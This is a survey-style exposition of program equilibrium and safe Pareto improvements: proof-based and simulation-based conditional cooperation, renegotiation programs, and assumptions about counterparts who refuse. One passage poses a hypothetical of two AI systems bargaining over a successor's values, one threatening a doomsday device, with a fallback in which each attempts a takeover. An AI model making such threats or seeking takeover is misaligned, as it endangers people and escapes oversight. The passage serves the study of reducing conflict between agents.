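The first condition is FairBot's. The second concerns a program that Bill did not submit, so it is a check on a counterfactual response, of the kind that asks about a different input. It changes the result against one of four opponents. Bill's payoff comes first:

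| Rose's program | Proof that it cooperates with PrudentBot? | Proof that it defects against always-defect? | Payoffs if Bill submits PrudentBot | Payoffs if Bill submits FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Yes | No | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Always defect | No | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to prove that FairBot defects against always-defect. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that always-defect cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this requires showing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PA+1 adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If PrudentBot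 used plain Peano arithmetic for both checks, it could no longer cooperate with its own copy.

Barasz and colleagues prove that even a cleverer program could not do without the second check, at least if its action depends only on what Peano arithmetic can prove about the opponent's reply to it. Suppose such a program provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds that proof, so it provably cooperates in return. Peano arithmetic then proves the same thing about FairBot's reply as about always-cooperate's, so the program must treat the two alike. To tell them apart, it has to check how they respond to a third program.

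However, PrudentBot looks at only one such response. Suppose Rose's program compares Bill's text with the text of d, defects if they match and cooperates otherwise. It passes both of PrudentBot's checks, and the two programs cooperate. But Bill could have earned 4 by submitting a copy of d with an extra space in it, which also always defects. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether one can usefully study programs that require a proof that the opponent is unexploitable. Such a proof would cover the opponent's replies to every program.

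### Proving that a search fails

PrudentBot's second check becomes even harder when proofs have a length limit. Suppose Rose submits DupocBot, and Bill submits a version of PrudentBot that searches for both proofs up to the same limit of k characters. Bill's program must prove that DupocBot would defect against always-defect. DupocBot would defect because it would find no proof that always-defect cooperates. Bill's program must therefore prove, in at most k characters, that no such proof of at most k characters exists.

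Duclaux and colleagues show that no general method can certify every failed search with so little work. They describe a program called AntiBot, which plays against itself. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, which cannot happen in a system that proves only true statements. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it does. A longer proof exists, since one can list every candidate proof within the limit and check that none of them works.

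Whether Bill's program can find its proof about DupocBot depends on an open question in logic: how many symbols a proof system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of length up to n. Logicians know that it needs at least n^c symbols for some positive number c, but not whether about n are enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if this consistency proof fits within the length limit, the length-limited PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with itself. If it does not fit, both pairs defect. The same question leaves nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their largest library unsettled; they settled the other 69.

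Löb's theorem gives DupocBots a short proof that they will cooperate with each other, but a proof of how a DupocBot would treat a defector may have to be longer than any proof the DupocBot searches through. This is a serious obstacle to counterfactual checks. The obvious remedy is to allow longer proofs for the counterfactual check, though the search would then take longer.

### Running the other program

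The most direct way for b to learn r(b) is to run r on b. If r works the same way, the two programs run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program on FairBot's text and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, every simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, the chain contains 99 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, each program above it copies that, and both players get 3. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here, the simulations take the place of earlier rounds.

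The program checks the same fact as FairBot, but only by sampling it. One run shows what r did on that occasion, not how likely r was to do it. Cooperating outright also costs something, because always-defect earns 4 with probability ε. Suppose Rose's program cooperates with probability p. Bill's then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and Rose's average payoff is

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is less than 2/3, Rose's expected payoff rises with p, so she does best when her program always cooperates, which earns her 3. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. Oesterheld later showed that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate and form an equilibrium, so players don't need to agree on a method beforehand.

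Like FairBot, the simulating version cooperates with always-cooperate. Suppose Bill adds PrudentBot's second check by first running r on always-defect, and defecting if r cooperates. This works against always-cooperate, but it spoils cooperation between two copies. Each copy cooperates with always-defect with probability ε, purely because of the outright cooperation, and the other copy then takes it for an easy target. If x is the probability that a copy cooperates with its twin, then

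x = ε + (1 − ε)²x, so x = 1/(2 − ε).

For small ε this is only about one half, because one mistake anywhere in the chain spreads to every program above it. Running r on always-defect twice, and defecting only if r cooperates both times, largely solves the problem. With ε at 0.01, the copies then cooperate about 99% of the time.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each of those simulations can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that if every program simulates both others with probability 1 − ε, the process may never end. For ε = 0.1, the probability that it ends is at most 1/9.

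Cooper and colleagues propose programs that use a sequence of random numbers to decide how many imaginary earlier rounds there have been. Each program runs the others with the start of the sequence removed, which places them in earlier rounds, and then responds to the resulting history. If all the programs share one random sequence, they halt with probability 1. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can then sustain every combination of average payoffs that a shared lottery can produce and that gives each player more than their minimax value.

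This result fails when each program has only its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects by hiring a lawyer, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, so two pirates acting together can hold the third below 10.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two can detect this in simulation, but they cannot tell whether pirate 1 will defect on the real occasion, and they cannot coordinate their response. Each hires a lawyer with probability 3/4, so both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, which comes to 13 on average. Overall, pirate 1 averages

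9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than cooperation pays. Punishing by defecting doesn't work either. Cooper and colleagues go on to prove that no programs that treat each other purely as things to run can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, provided that they don't punish by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain it, because they compare texts.

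Cooper and colleagues show that private randomness is enough to recover the wide range of outcomes, apart from those that need a shared lottery, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. They also describe a trust game in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. Sending the money doubles it to $6, and player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4.

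Suppose player 2's program keeps everything with probability q. If player 1 runs that program once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 is fair, player 2 averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q). At q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 that player 2 gets by always being fair. If player 1 runs the program twice and requires a fair result both times, player 2 averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2, so player 2 can't gain by sometimes keeping everything. Player 2's program doesn't need to check anything, because player 1 does better by sending the $3 and getting $4 back than by keeping it.

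### Programs that resist checking

Proofs are of little use against code that nobody can analyse. If a program's code is too tangled for a short proof that it will cooperate, DupocBot defects, even if the program would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will output. Simulation avoids this difficulty, because a program can run its counterpart without understanding it.

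Searching for proofs is also slow, because going through all possible texts takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter, so a programmer can put a suitable proof first. Two DupocBots that start with the proof of their own cooperation finish in a fraction of a second. A counterpart who wants cooperation therefore has an incentive to write readable code, and could supply the proof as well.

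Bill can always compute r(d), but he might also want to know whether r defects against every program that always defects, however that program is written. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every r, however fast the computer, though there may be an easy proof for a simple r.

No program does best against every opponent. For any program Bill might choose, Rose could submit one that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with always-defect, so it defects against FairBot, which protects itself by defecting against always-defect. They don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they also construct a family of cooperative but slow programs, WaitFairBots, whose cooperation takes ever stronger axioms to prove. Any program of the same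 general type as FairBot and PrudentBot that defects against always-defect will fail to cooperate with the slower WaitFairBots.

### Avoiding exploitation and deterring defection

To avoid exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bill's program has to check only r(b), the other program's reply to the one he submitted. Checking its reply to a different program instead does not guarantee this. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called DBot, which simulates its opponent's reply to always-defect and then plays the opposite move. DBot earns 4 against always-cooperate, but always-defect defects against its own copy, so DBot cooperates with it and gets 0.

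A more careful rule can fail in the same way. EBot, from the same library, defects against any program that cooperates with always-defect. It cooperates with the remaining programs if they cooperate with always-cooperate. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both always-cooperate and always-defect, so it passes EBot's tests and EBot cooperates with it. But EBot defects against always-cooperate, so OBot defects against EBot and earns 4. EBot could have detected this only by running its opponent on EBot, which it never does.

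Checking r(b) protects Bill, but it doesn't explain why Rose would submit a program that cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats these questions separately for two FairBots. Löb's theorem shows that the programs cooperate, and a further step must show that neither player gains by switching. If Rose switches to a program that defects against Bill's FairBot, no proof of her cooperation exists, so FairBot defects and she gets 1 instead of 3. As with the exact-copy program, her incentive comes from how Bill's program would respond to programs she did not submit.

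Neither FairBot checks those replies in the other. The players do need to know about them when they choose their programs, but they need not be certain. Suppose Bill thinks that Rose's program is always-cooperate with probability p and DupocBot otherwise. Submitting always-defect would earn him 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, which is no better than the 3 he gets from mutual cooperation if p is at most 2/3. Duclaux and colleagues find something similar in their library of eight programs. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and DupocBot is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria.

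PrudentBot also gives Rose a reason to make her cooperation conditional, because she earns 0 against it with always-cooperate and 3 with FairBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could eliminate the unconditional cooperators from a population, which would leave always-defect with fewer programs to exploit.

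## Why an unchecked counterpart can exploit an offer of compromise

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program protects its owner from exploitation if it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Bargaining brings a different danger. If an agent offers to make conflict less harmful, the other side may find it worthwhile to demand more, and the agent can end up worse off. A safe Pareto improvement therefore has to make conflict less harmful without changing either side's demands, and each side needs some assurance that the other's demands have stayed the same.

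### Softer conflict, same demands

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil under a desert between them. Each can claim the desert or leave it to the other, with or without an army. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a devastating war, which they would avoid if both sent only their leaders. But a country with an army can invade one without, so each is better off with an army whatever the other does.

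Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The parliaments don't know what the commissions will choose and can't put a probability on war. They can still improve matters by telling both commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each commission then faces the same choice as before, between claiming and yielding, with the same rewards, so if it would have claimed the desert with an army, it should now claim it with its leader. If both claim, the result is a harmless stand-off instead of a war.

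This reasoning assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would serve them better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

In the formal definition, Π(Γ) is the outcome when the representatives play the original game Γ, and Π(Γˢ) is the outcome when they play a modified game Γˢ instead. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

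u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty.

The certainty is what makes the improvement "safe". The players can agree to it without estimating how the original game would have gone.

Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Bobbesia disarmed unconditionally, Aliceland could keep its army and take the desert. Even if Aliceland disarmed too, it could gain by letting its commission recognize that a clash of leaders is harmless, because the commission would then claim the desert more readily. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have each side submit a program that plays the modified game if the other program is identical, and otherwise claims the desert with an army. They prove that every safe Pareto improvement is the result of some program equilibrium, as long as the original way of playing gives each player at least their minimax value.

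DiGiovanni and colleagues define safe Pareto improvements for programs in general. Suppose the players would have submitted the programs p = (p₁, p₂), and a transformation f replaces these with (f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)). Let U be the players' payoffs in the program game. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for both players and every possible p, and at least one player does strictly better for some p.

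### How a renegotiation program works

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such a transformation out of renegotiation programs. A renegotiation program keeps its default demands, but switches to an agreed better outcome if the defaults clash and the other side's program also switches. It consists of a default program, which is the commitment its owner would use if no safe Pareto improvement were on offer, and a renegotiation function, which maps any outcome to one at least as good for both players. In the Scheduling Game, for example, the function could replace every failed meeting with a meeting in Slot 3 and leave successful meetings unchanged.

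Their Algorithm 1 runs as follows when player 1's program reads player 2's:

1. Check whether player 2's program also has the form of Algorithm 1, with any default program and any renegotiation function. If it doesn't, run player 1's default program on it and return the resulting action.
2. If it does, extract player 2's default program from the code. Work out the default outcome, meaning the pair of actions the two default programs return when they read each other.
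3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to this default outcome.
4. If the two functions propose the same outcome, return player 1's part in it.
5. If the proposals differ, return player 1's part in the default outcome.

Suppose the default programs in the Scheduling Game are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2". By default, the players fail to meet and get 0 each. If both players' renegotiation functions propose Slot 3, they meet there and get 1 each. If player 2's function proposes Slot 2 instead, the proposals differ and the meeting fails. It also fails if player 2 submits "always Slot 2" without any renegotiation.

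Renegotiation is a safe Pareto improvement when both players use the same renegotiation function, because they either keep the default outcome or replace it with one that is at least as good for both.

The second step also protects the demands, because it runs each default program on the other default program rather than on the full program with its offer to renegotiate. A default program therefore receives the same input whether its counterpart renegotiates or submits the bare default, so it can't demand more from a counterpart who offers a softer outcome.

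DiGiovanni gives a starker example in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. Two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. By default, one would demand a 50% share, and the other would demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree. But both programs propose the same less harmful fallback to replace open conflict, in which each side attempts to take over without any doomsday device. This outcome is still bad, but both prefer it to the device, and neither has reduced its demand.

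### An offer that backfires

Algorithm 1 offers a fallback only to programs of the same form. A cruder offer shows why the restriction matters. Suppose Bill and Rose are dividing a pie worth 100, and a war over it would leave each with −50. Rose can demand 50, which Bill will accept, or 80, which she thinks he will accept with probability 0.7. If he refuses, they go to war.

Bill now considers offering a fallback worth 0 to each of them in place of war. The value of each demand to Rose depends on the terms of his offer:

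| Bill's offer | Rose demands 50 | Rose demands 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 50 | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−50) = 41 |
| Unconditional fallback | 50 | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56 |
| Fallback, but not for anyone who raised their demand because of it | 50 | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−50) = 41 |

Without a fallback, Rose demands 50 and she and Bill each get 50. If Bill offers an unconditional fallback, she demands 80, which leaves him with 20 if he accepts and 0 if he refuses. If Rose has judged him correctly, he averages 14. The offer raises her average payoff by 6, lowers his by 36, and increases the chance of a clash from zero to 30%. If Bill withholds the fallback from anyone who raised their demand because of it, Rose goes back to demanding 50.

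DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The same weakness appears in Algorithm 2, a published proposal by DiGiovanni and colleagues that lets each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, so that the players don't have to make exactly the same proposal. They argue that each player's set should include a fallback that gives both players at least their worst payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, this is a payoff of 1 each. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the algorithm makes this offer to any program of the same general form, however aggressively that program renegotiates, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating harder. DiGiovanni now writes that the algorithm needs reworking. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple repair, but he has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

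### Participation independence

Bill needs a condition that his program can apply. Participation independence, one of the two conditions in DiGiovanni's agenda, would require Rose's demands to be the same as if Bill had refused the safe Pareto improvement.

Suppose Rose submits a program that demands 80 from anyone who offers a fallback and 50 from everyone else. Her demands fail the condition, because she would have asked Bill for only 50 if he had refused to take part. If Bill's program withholds the fallback for this reason, demanding 80 is worth 41 to her, and she does better with a program that always demands 50.

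Algorithm 1 applies the condition by checking the form of Rose's program, without running it on every version of Bill's. Her program qualifies for the fallback only if it has the right form. In that case, her default program reads only Bill's default program, so it demands 50 whether or not he offers a fallback.

DiGiovanni's working definition has two parts. Let pᵢ be the default program of agent *i*, let f be the safe Pareto improvement, and let d(·) be the demands that a program makes. Participation independence requires that:

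- d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ), so that adding renegotiation to the default program leaves its demands unchanged;
- agent *i* would have chosen the same pᵢ if its counterpart had submitted a default program without renegotiation.

The form of Algorithm 1 guarantees unchanged demands, and independent choice guarantees an unchanged default program.

When the condition holds, Bill can't lose by taking part. He faces the same demand from Rose's submitted program whether or not he offers a fallback, and the offer only makes a refusal less harmful.

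However, the condition does not rule out every way in which the prospect of a fallback could raise Rose's demand. She could submit a default program that demands 80 from everyone. If she thinks Bill will offer a fallback with probability s, this program is worth

41 + 15s

to her, which is more than 50 if s is above 0.6. Her demand is the same whether or not he takes part, so she passes the test. Bill averages 14 if he offers the fallback and −1 if he doesn't, so he is right to offer it to *this* program. But he would have received 50 from a Rose who expected no fallback. To exclude this case, he would need foreknowledge independence, which he can't check from her code.

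### The argument for verification

In the agenda, DiGiovanni says that agents need to verify each other's counterfactual behaviour because they might otherwise worry that "others will exploit their offer of a Pareto improvement". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A fallback makes disagreement less costly.
2. When disagreement is less costly, an agent may demand more.
3. An agent offers a fallback only if the offer won't worsen its own position.
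4. To be sure of this, it has to compare what its counterpart demands with what the counterpart would have demanded from someone who refused to take part.
5. It therefore has to verify a counterfactual.

A fallback is meant to make disagreement less harmful, but this affects Rose's decision only if she expects the fallback to apply. Under Algorithm 1, it applies only if both programs propose the same outcome. If she thinks the proposals will match half the time, demanding 80 is worth 48.5 to her, so she keeps her demand at 50. An unreliable fallback therefore gives her less reason to demand more, but it also prevents fewer wars.

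#### When cheaper conflict raises demands

How much Rose demands depends on how confident she is. Let q be the probability she gives to Bill accepting 80. With war as the alternative, demanding 80 pays if

80q − 50(1 − q) > 50,

which means that q is above 10/13, or about 0.77. With a fallback worth 0, it pays if q is above 0.625. The offer changes her demand only if q lies between these two values. A more confident Rose would have demanded 80 anyway, and a less confident one demands 50 in both cases.

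A fallback also makes refusing less harmful to Bill. If he therefore accepted a demand of 80 less than 62.5% of the time, and Rose knew it, she would go back to demanding 50. But then Bill would be bargaining harder because of the fallback, just as he fears Rose will, and two agents who both do this may clash more often than they would without a fallback.

Conflict can become cheaper without changing anyone's incentives if the other outcomes improve in step. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make this part of their definition. They set aside options that no rational player would choose, and require what remains of the new game to have the same structure as what remains of the old one. Each player's new payoffs must be a rescaled version of their old ones, with no outcome worse for anyone and at least one better for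 someone. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each decide whether to dare or swerve:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. In both games, a player does better to dare if the other dares with probability below 1/6, so the same beliefs lead to the same choices, even though each player's payoff from a crash rises by 7, from −9 to −2. If only the crash payoff had changed, daring would have been better whenever the other player dared with probability below 2/5.

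The players achieve the new payoffs by committing to actions and payments in the original game. For instance, player 2 can also concede in that game, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this unprompted. But the players can commit that if player 1 dares and player 2 swerves in the new game, player 2 will concede in the original game and player 1 will pay 3 to player 2, giving them payoffs of 5 and 3.

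Bill and Rose can't do the same with their pie. Their possible settlements, 50–50 and 20–80, already divide all of it, so no change to either settlement can help one player without hurting the other, and both must stay as they are. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs of the same player unchanged leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged, so war would still be worth −50. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that contracts with an outside party can overcome such limits in almost any game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

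Otherwise, Rose could appoint a representative and tell it to treat the fallback as worth −50, as the two parliaments do in the oil story. The representative would demand 50. But Rose could gain by secretly telling it the true value, so Bill would have to check her instructions. Surrogate goals work similarly. They give an agent a new goal for others to threaten instead of the one its principal cares about.

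#### Offering a fallback as a gamble

The claim that an agent offers a fallback only if the offer won't worsen its position is too strict if it means that Bill must never lose, because he might accept some risk of exploitation to avoid war.

Suppose Rose is either *stubborn*, and demands 80 whatever Bill offers, or *opportunistic*, and demands 80 only if there is an unconditional fallback. Bill refuses a demand of 80 with probability 0.3, as she expects. His average payoffs are:

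| | No fallback | Unconditional fallback | Fallback only for the stubborn Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose is stubborn** | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| **Rose is opportunistic** | 50 | 14 | 50 |

An unconditional offer gains Bill 15 if his counterpart is stubborn and loses him 36 if she is opportunistic. Even without a check, it is worth making if he thinks she is stubborn with probability above 36/51, or about 71%. The conditional offer is at least as good in both cases, so he has a strong reason to want the check.

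#### Alternatives to the comparison

If Bill looked only at Rose's actual demand and offered the fallback when it was 50 or less, the fallback would never be used, because he already accepts such demands. An opportunistic Rose would go back to demanding 50, and nobody would need to examine a counterfactual. But a stubborn Rose would still demand 80, which leads to war.

If the fallback is unconditional, the stubborn Rose and the opportunistic Rose both demand 80. They differ only in what they would have demanded without the fallback. To protect himself from the opportunistic Rose and avoid war with the stubborn one, Bill has to find out what Rose would have demanded. A limit on demands would also require the players to agree on what counts as reasonable, and safe Pareto improvements are attractive partly because they avoid that dispute.

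Bill could instead offer a less generous fallback. If it is worth −25 to each side and q is 0.7, demanding 80 is worth 48.5 to Rose, so she stays at 50. Bill can offer this fallback to everyone without checking her program, and it halves the damage of a war. But he has to know how confident she is. If she put q at 0.75, she would still demand 50 with war as the alternative, but with this fallback demanding 80 would be worth 53.75, and she would be tempted to raise her demand.

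Bill might also rely on promises if he can check afterwards whether they were kept. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) constructs safe Pareto improvements from commitments of this kind.

#### Belief in place of verification

Even if Bill has to compare Rose's actual demand with what she would have demanded had he offered no fallback, a well-founded belief about the latter might be enough. He might know that she settled on 80 before anyone had thought of a fallback, or that she has always demanded 80 from people who offered none. If such evidence makes him more than 71% confident that she is stubborn, he gains on average by making the offer.

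This is a good reply to the claim that Bill *must* verify. But the belief is harder to maintain than it looks, because an opportunistic Rose gains 6 if she convinces Bill that she is stubborn and he offers the fallback unconditionally. A record of how she bargained when no fallback was available also helps only if Bill can tell that her policy hasn't changed since. Evidence she can't easily fake, such as a reliably dated commitment, would help him more than her reputation or her word.

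Players still need beliefs about their counterparts when programs do the verification. In the framework of DiGiovanni and colleagues, the proof that players will prefer to renegotiate assumes something about how counterparts who refuse would treat them. But the check means Bill doesn't have to form an opinion about whether Rose's program would raise its demand in response to his offer, because his own program will check this.

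The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in its last step. A reliable check lets Bill offer a fallback to stubborn bargainers without rewarding opportunistic ones, whatever the odds of meeting each. Without a check, he needs favourable odds, a fallback too poor to tempt anyone, or some other evidence about Rose. DiGiovanni himself leaves open whether some safe Pareto improvements could work without precisely verifiable counterfactuals.

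### What program games provide for free

In a program game, Bill's check is easy. His program recognises the form of Rose's, finds her default program inside it and runs that program on his own default. The rules of the game supply what each step needs.

The rules make all code readable. Bill's program needs to have Rose's actual code and to know that this code will act for her. Readability can also help an exploiter. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

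Bill's program also has to recognise Rose's as a renegotiation program, which Algorithm 1 does by checking its form. This is much easier than working out how an arbitrary program would respond to every possible offer, because any program of the right form leaves its default demands alone. But a program with a different structure could behave the same way. Bill's program would then treat it as one that refuses to renegotiate, and the two could end up at war even though both owners wanted the fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that reading code exactly and recognising such templates are idealisations, and leave relaxing them to later work. They also assume that both players are willing to enter the program game.

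Finally, the players choose their programs independently, so Rose's default program can't be a reaction to Bill's offer. DiGiovanni's June 2026 bargaining model drops this assumption, along with the assumption that agents can verify each other's source code. Its agents can commit gradually, announce some commitments early, and open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments.

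Suppose Rose sees Bill's program, with its conditional fallback, before she chooses her own. She then knows that he will offer the fallback to any renegotiation program. If she submits one whose default is "demand 80 from everyone", she can expect 56. If his program had no fallback, she would have chosen a default that demands 50. Her demands violate participation independence, because his offer has changed her choice of default program. But her program still passes every check in Algorithm 1, because it has the right form and its default would also demand 80 from a refuser.

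## What has to be assumed about counterparts who refuse the offer

Algorithm 1 stops a participant from raising her demand in response to Bill's fallback, because her default program never reads his offer. But if a counterpart refuses to take part, her program reads all of Bill's program, including the offer, and can respond to it in any way she chooses.

Suppose Bill and Rose are again dividing a pie worth 100, and war would leave each of them at −50. Rose submits a program that has no renegotiation function and demands 80 from anyone who offers a fallback and 50 from everyone else. Bill's program checks hers, finds no renegotiation function, and so withholds the fallback and runs his default. The default accepts a demand of 80 with probability 0.7, which gives him an expected payoff of −1. If he had submitted only the default, Rose's program would have demanded 50 and he would have received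 50.

Checking Rose's counterfactual response doesn't help Bill here. His program could run hers against his default without the offer and find that she would have demanded only 50, but his program already contains the offer she is reacting to. It could respond to every such increase in her demand with war. That might deter a Rose who foresaw it, but if it didn't, Bill would be left with −50. DiGiovanni therefore treats refusers as a separate risk, which agents will accept only if they hold suitable beliefs about how refusers behave.

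### The no-punishment assumption

DiGiovanni and colleagues state the belief they need as Assumption 4 of their paper: players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. Let b be Bill's renegotiation program and b₀ its default. Let r be any program that Bill thinks Rose might submit and that doesn't end up renegotiating with b, either because it has the wrong form or because it proposes a different outcome. The assumption requires that:

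- r(b) = r(b₀), so Rose's program treats Bill's offer to renegotiate exactly as it would treat his bare default;
- b₀(r) = b₀(r₀) if r is a renegotiation program with default r₀ and b₀ is a program Bill would choose given his beliefs, so his default doesn't treat Rose differently for offering to renegotiate.

The equation r(b) = r(b₀) compares one program's outputs on two inputs, and Bill could check it if he could see her program, r. But he has to decide whether to make the offer before he sees r, so he needs the equation to hold for every program he considers possible.

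*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the paper by Macé and colleagues, describes a similar belief for two nations dividing a territory. Aliceland agrees to replace war with something less harmful only if Bobbesia bargains as it would have without the proposal. Aliceland also believes that if Bobbesia doesn't meet this condition, it will bargain exactly as if Aliceland had proposed nothing.

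The argument for this belief is that a refuser gains nothing by punishing. Bill's program treats a refuser just as his bare default would, so each demand Rose could make has the same chance of success and the same risk of war against the program as against the default. Demanding 80 is therefore worth less to her than demanding 50, whether or not he has offered a fallback. She would profit from demanding more only if she could collect the fallback, which she can't do because she refused it.

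This argument assumes that Rose reads Bill's program accurately and cares only about her payoff. It doesn't cover a Rose who punishes by mistake or out of spite, or who relies on a rough impression that people who make offers are soft. The offer can still be worth making if Bill might meet such a Rose. In the pie example, the fallback raises his average by 15 against a participant who would have demanded 80 anyway, and lowers it by 51 against the punishing refuser. If the fallback matters only in these two cases, the offer is worth making as long as Bill thinks the participant is more than 3.4 times as likely as the punishing refuser.

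### Why each player then prefers to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues use the assumption to prove their Proposition 2, which concerns subjective equilibria. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are correct. Suppose Bill was going to submit b₀. He now considers making it the default of a renegotiation program instead. Rose's program might do one of three things:

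1. It might not renegotiate at all. Bill's program then runs b₀ on hers, so his action is the same as before. By the no-punishment assumption, so is hers, and his payoff doesn't change.
2. It might renegotiate but propose a different outcome. Both programs then play their default outcome. By the same assumption, this is what would have happened if Bill had submitted b₀, so his payoff again doesn't change.
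3. It might propose the same outcome. The players then get the default outcome or something at least as good for both.

Bill therefore never loses by renegotiating, and he gains on average if he sees any chance that a matching proposal will turn a failed negotiation into an agreement. If he sees none, he is indifferent, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that he renegotiates anyway. The same reasoning applies to Rose. For every subjective equilibrium in which someone doesn't renegotiate, there is another, with the same beliefs, in which everyone does.

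Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid much of this problem by having the players make a joint, binding agreement before the game starts, so neither has to submit a program containing an offer the other may turn down. In a program game, each player acts alone, and the result depends on what each believes about counterparts who refuse.

Proposition 2 holds for any renegotiation function, so it doesn't ensure that the players choose the same one. In the Scheduling Game, Slot 1 gives 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, Slot 2 gives the reverse, Slot 3 gives 1 to each, and a failed meeting gives both nothing. Player 1 might propose turning every failed meeting into a meeting at Slot 1, while player 2 proposes Slot 2. They still don't meet, though both are willing to renegotiate. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, because the players have to choose among safe Pareto improvements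 (SPIs) and may disagree about them as they did about the original bargain.

### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players can nevertheless count on a certain minimum. The Pareto meet minimum gives each player their worst payoff among the efficient, or Pareto-optimal, outcomes:

(min u₁(a), min u₂(a)), with each minimum taken over all efficient outcomes a.

In the Scheduling Game, Slots 1 and 2 are efficient, as are lotteries between them. Slot 3 is inefficient because Slot 1 gives player 2 the same payoff and player 1 a higher one. The worst efficient outcome is Slot 2 for player 1 and Slot 1 for player 2, and each gives that player a payoff of 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as Slot 3.

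The Pareto meet minimum is what a player would get by giving in completely. Macé and colleagues consider two nations that can split a territory worth 100 in any way, with war costing each of them 50. A nation that surrenders the whole territory gets 0, so the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for each. They credit Rabin (1994) and Santos (2000) with showing that players who know each other's strategies exactly get at least this much in equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues want the same guarantee for players whose beliefs about each other may be wrong.

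DiGiovanni explains the choice of this level by arguing that the other side has no perverse incentive to hold out if the fallback gives it no more than complete surrender would. The pie example shows that this explanation is incomplete. If Bill and Rose could split the pie in any way, their Pareto meet minimum would also be 0 each, which is what Bill's unconditional fallback gave them. That fallback gave Rose no more than surrender would, but it led her to demand 80 instead of 50 because it removed the penalty for demanding too much.

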